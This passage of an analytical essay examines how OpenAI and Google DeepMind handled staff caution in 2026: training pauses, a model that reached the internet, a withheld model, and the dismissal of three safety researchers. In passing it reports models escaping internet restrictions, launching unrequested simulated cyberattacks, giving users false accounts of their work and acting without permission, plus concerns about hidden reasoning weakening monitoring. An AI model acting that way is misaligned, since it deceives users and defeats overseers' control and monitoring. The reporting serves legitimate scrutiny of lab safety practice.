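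Scandinaro's case shows how little one can tell from a job title. He led Preparedness for about five months before OpenAI gave him narrower work on self-improving AI. That could be a demotion, since he no longer has overall responsibility for catastrophic risks. But OpenAI's leaders consider self-improvement one of the most important developments in the field, and an ambitious safety researcher might well have asked for the job.

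## What happens when caution conflicts with a release

Pay and computing power are poor evidence of how a lab treats people who urge caution, because those people may do any job in the company. Their treatment is easier to see when their caution would delay something the company wants. OpenAI faced several such decisions between July and November 2026 and disclosed a good deal about them. Much less is public about Google DeepMind, where the best-known dispute is about a document published late.

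### OpenAI's pauses and launches

OpenAI sells a powerful line of models called Astra and a cheaper one called Sol. The September launch dates in the table below come from Mynavi News' Japanese report *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026). Most of the other information in the table comes from OpenAI's statements.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted the restriction |
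|---|---|---|
| July | Paused some internal use of models that could run code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Slowed development of Astra | Its own tests of Astra |
| August | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold until 28 August | The attack and the tests of Astra |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training gained limited internet access |
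| 22 September | Released GPT-6 Sol | |
| 28 September | Announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests of that model |
| 29 September | Released GPT-6.1 Sol | |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | |

The slowdown of 7 August followed an existing OpenAI rule. The company's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards once a model under development reaches the "Critical" level of danger, even if there are no plans to release it. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra's cyberattack abilities had reached that level. A few days later, Axios added that this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model specifically because of such abilities.

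On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level but judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. Astra went on sale two days later, 27 days after the slowdown. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it gave no original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much longer customers waited.

The August pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI said the tighter security had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". The September pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also abandoned the model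 that had prompted the pause. Training resumed on 1 October, but without access to the live internet. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) notes that such access is useful for teaching a model to browse. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had also spent a vast amount of computing power searching its own systems for weaknesses.

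For 11 days, these restrictions kept OpenAI's model-builders from training its most capable models, which is work they value. The company still launched two Sol models in that time, presumably because it had already trained them. A pause in training doesn't interrupt launches unless it lasts long enough to delay the next model. Customers who followed only the announcements would have seen three new models in less than four weeks.

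### Warnings before the incidents

Both pauses came after something had gone wrong. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a 29 September report in *The New York Times* that employees had told executives about weaknesses in security and model monitoring before some of the agents escaped. If that is right, OpenAI made its most expensive changes after an accident, although staff had already asked for some improvement. This is close to the Palisade complaint about how much influence safety work has, though not about how much praise it gets.

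Such warnings look better in hindsight. Staff at a company of several thousand people probably warn about many things that never happen, and an executive can't act on all of them. It would help to know whether the executives had started fixing the problems before July, and how many other warnings they had received.

OpenAI's own testing suggests that its caution had been concentrated on the models it sold. The company concluded that the safeguards on the models it was selling at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it had left those safeguards off in its own test. There was a technical reason for this, since safeguards can hide how capable a model is. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks the practice is common. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch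 of safety testing". Before July, an employee who asked for more care in an internal experiment could not point to customers, reporters and regulators who would notice a failure, as an employee can before a launch.

The September incident involved a smaller conflict between caution and work in progress. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In September a human reviewer acknowledged an alert, but about two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. OpenAI's report mentions confusion about whether the run should have stopped. That confusion may fully explain the delay, but people can also fear the embarrassment of halting an expensive run for a false alarm, and unclear rules make that fear worse. Someone still has to give the stop order, but the company has since built a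 system that cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### The model OpenAI withheld

GPT-6.1 Astra reflects better on OpenAI because the company acted on test results before releasing the model. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI cancelled a planned October launch over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, sometimes gave users a false account of what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it might have preferred to announce the model.

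Researchers urged caution about GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI shelved the release, as they wanted. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, so a safety leader became the public face of an important choice. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying there is "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Nobody has named the researchers who raised the concerns or reported whether their managers thanked them.

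Altman instead described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He has a point, since few customers want an assistant that lies about its work. But if so, caution and commercial interest coincided, as Neel Nanda thinks they usually do, and the case is less useful for judging how OpenAI acts when caution only costs it money. The loss was also limited, because OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day.

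The standard was also partly relative, because the testers compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face attack, GPT-6 Astra never tried to attack surrounding systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of trials. But Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reported that on the day OpenAI announced the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than its predecessors, including by launching simulated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The tests differed, so both results can be correct, but the institute's study is a reason to doubt that being no worse than the last model is a demanding requirement.

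In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was the company's first public model rated "High" for the ability to speed up AI development, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. The rating led to conditions on the release but did not prevent it. The framework is designed to work this way, so people who think some models should never be released will find it inadequate however well OpenAI follows it.

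### Reviews and safety cases

OpenAI set out its new procedure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Researchers first train and test a model in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally customers get it. The model needs a safety review before it moves to each new stage. OpenAI said these requirements slow its releases and cited GPT-6.1 Astra as one model it had held back.

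It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of going ahead. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had more modestly called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

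A safety case could change who has to speak up. Without one, training continues unless somebody objects and persuades colleagues who want to carry on. If the company requires one, those colleagues must first write down why carrying on is safe. A cautious employee then only has to find a mistake in their argument, which is less lonely than demanding a halt.

OpenAI's safety case for the training involved in the September incident assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption failed, the company had a written reason to stop, and it did. But the case had been wrong, and the people who wrote it may have been too confident. The effect on cautious staff will depend on who writes safety cases and whether reviewers suffer for rejecting them.

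OpenAI's leaders still make the final decision under the Preparedness Framework, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that in 2024 OpenAI made this committee independent and gave it the power to delay a release. The company's posts on the August pause and the release of Astra don't mention the committee. Under the November procedure, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions and the committee may oversee them, so a decision could receive neither review nor oversight. An employee who disagrees with management therefore doesn't seem to have a right to a second opinion.

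### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October, the day it resumed training. Tomek Korbak was on its safety team, while Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Wang had signed the open letter on pacing AI development. Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does but very happy that he was allowed to say so, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

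They had campaigned inside the company to keep models' reasoning visible. Current models write out working notes before they answer, and OpenAI's investigators used such notes to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide the notes. Balesni took the proposal to a board member and a senior executive. He also removed company secrets from a version and shared it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt.

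Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the attack, and METR had brought in Greenblatt to help. Korbak had argued internally that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outsiders couldn't see OpenAI's intellectual property.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported on a new technique in Astra. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks, and its investigators suspected Greenblatt was the source. They called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

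| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of disappearing messages | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and his use of disappearing messages | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem |

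All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they received no written explanation. Wang says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access to the executive's email, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

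OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It said it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns, is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and generally keeps employment matters private. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the full statement. OpenAI has not revealed what information the researchers mishandled, what the further breach was or whether it told them.

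Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and different for each person, yet the company dismissed all three at the same hour. That isn't conclusive, since one investigation can uncover different faults in different people, and an employer that fears leaks will want to dismiss everyone at once. Wang's case is the hardest for OpenAI to defend on the public facts, because the only reason she reports is one the company says was not the problem. Unless her account of the meeting is incomplete, the company must have had another reason that it hasn't disclosed.

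Some of the facts favour OpenAI. It let the three criticise it in public, and it gave Korbak the METR job. Days before the dismissals, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because its own testers had concerns. It later announced that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company, so it didn't use the dismissals to shut outsiders out, as the three had feared it would. However, METR said OpenAI redacted some of what METR could publish. Anthropic also guards its designs. It gave METR "employee-like access" that month but told staff not to share information about model architectures.

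Others recall Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two similar disputes are a reason for suspicion, but they could also mean that safety researchers are more likely than other staff to break secrecy rules in good faith, because they often work with outsiders.

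OpenAI may welcome caution about a particular model as long as the discussion stays inside the company, but be much less tolerant when the argument concerns its future designs and involves outsiders. That would explain how it could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and dismiss these researchers in the same week without contradicting itself. This is a guess, and it doesn't depend on whether the three broke the rules.

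### Why one case can silence other people

An employee who hears about the dismissals doesn't need to believe the researchers in order to become more careful. Suppose she has $1.5 million in stock that she would lose with her job, and used to put the risk of losing it by raising a concern with an outside group at 0.1%. The expected cost was $1,500. She now thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI was punishing the three for their views. If it was, she puts her own risk at 5%, and if it wasn't, at 0.1% as before. Her overall risk is

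0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 1.57%

and the expected cost is about $23,550, almost 16 times what it was. These numbers are invented, but the employee in the example thinks OpenAI was probably in the right, and she still has a much stronger reason to keep quiet. The benefit of speaking up hasn't changed, and most of it goes to other people.

Secrecy adds to the effect. OpenAI has not explained exactly which rule the researchers broke, so the safest course for other employees is to avoid talking to outsiders at all, even when the rules allow it. The researchers' letter of 8 October asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A clear rule would help even if OpenAI never disclosed anything more about the three researchers.

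Zvi Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that a company can't undo such an effect by announcing that it welcomes criticism, because every company would announce that. Its conduct has to show staff that speaking up will be "at worst neutral for your career". This is a lower standard than the Palisade complaint's, which was about celebration.

The evidence that employees are afraid comes mainly from the people OpenAI dismissed. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues are now scared to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Mowshowitz noticed that people still at OpenAI hadn't commented on the case, which could reflect fear or ordinary discretion. More than two dozen people at OpenAI and Anthropic still spoke to Axios in November, though anonymously. David Robinson did speak two days after the dismissals, but he was announcing his resignation.

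Companies also have a reason to avoid frightening people. Wiblin points out that they worry staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. A safety researcher with other job offers has some protection that no policy provides, but junior employees and those whose visas depend on the job have much less.

The Reuters paraphrase was far too mild if the researchers are right that OpenAI punished people for urging caution. If the company is right, the case is about confidentiality and isn't evidence of what OpenAI rewards. The public facts fit either account, and perhaps a mixture in which OpenAI responded more harshly to real but minor breaches because the people involved had become a nuisance.

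### Google DeepMind's safety documents

Google's most prominent dispute was over the timing of a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish the card until mid-April, and critics said even that version lacked detail. Google had promised governments that it would report publicly on the abilities and risks of its important models. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking that promise.

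Google replied that the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model before releasing it, and that it was keeping its commitments. The distinction between an experiment and a full release has some value, because a company can learn from a limited trial. But the distinction is harder to defend when the trial is open to the public, as this one was within days, because people who use an experimental model face the same risks as those who use a finished one.

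Google DeepMind's launch went ahead without the model card, so of the two tasks, the card was the one that could be late. This fits Kerr's point about visible work, since few people besides specialists notice a missing model card. Nobody has shown that anyone at Google DeepMind asked for the release to wait, so the episode isn't an example of a company overruling or punishing an objector.

Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how current models are evaluated through automated tests and by specialist teams who try to defeat the safeguards. Gemini's documentation reports separately on harmful content and on advanced capabilities. For Gemini 4 and its successors, the number of tests reported matters less than whether outsiders can read the results on the day of release and whether a bad result could have postponed the release. Even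 a long document published on time can describe a release that managers had decided on weeks before the tests ended.

Google DeepMind's 2026 controversy over its Pentagon contract was about who may use its models. Alex Turner resigned in protest, and nothing he has said suggests that the company forced him out. Google DeepMind has no known case like OpenAI's, which could mean that it handles disagreement better, or that its staff disagree less or are more discreet.

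### Legal protection for people who object

OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May describing how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) treats its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says it goes beyond current legal requirements in places. Both the law and the code cover employees who raise concerns.

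The California law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

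The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A model-builder who urges caution may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general protection for people who report illegal conduct. The law also doesn't list outside research groups among those to whom an employee may report, so it would probably do little for someone dismissed for talking to one. It covers only catastrophic dangers, so it doesn't protect someone for saying that a launch should wait a month for better tests.

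The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Few of the employees in this dispute could use this protection, since OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, outside the EU. The code of practice is voluntary, but it addresses the Palisade complaint more directly than any of these laws. It lists incentives that discourage staff from taking excessive risks, and anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, among the signs of a healthy attitude to risk. OpenAI and Google have both signed it. Publishing the results of such surveys would be an easy way for either company to answer its critics.

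The United States has no federal law that specifically protects AI employees who raise concerns. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says there are signs that large majorities in the new Congress might support one. Such a law would make speaking up less risky, but it couldn't make managers value it. Company policies have the same limit. They can help an employee keep a job after raising a concern, but a manager can still give the promotion or the interesting project to someone else for reasons that no one could challenge in court.

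### Outside grades and auditors

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind received a C.

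The index considers whether a company has a whistleblowing policy and whether outsiders can read it. This gives companies a reason to publish one, and earlier in 2025 the institute credited OpenAI as the only company to have published its full policy. But that policy was already public when OpenAI dismissed its three researchers, and outsiders who read it still can't tell whether the company treated the researchers fairly. Graders who work from documents can learn what a company has promised its staff, but very little about whom it promotes.

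Auditors working inside the company could find out more. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. OpenAI and Google already have safety staff, so forming a safety team should be easy for them. How demanding the audits are will depend on what the auditors may examine, and the deadline for hiring them falls a month before the standards are due.

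To learn what a company rewards, auditors would have to look beyond security and test results. With access to personnel records, they could compare the bonuses and promotions of people who objected to a release with those of similar colleagues who didn't. They could also read the evidence behind a disputed dismissal without publishing it, which would have been useful in October. But the company would be paying the auditors, so any who wanted to keep the contract would have the same reason to be agreeable as an employee.
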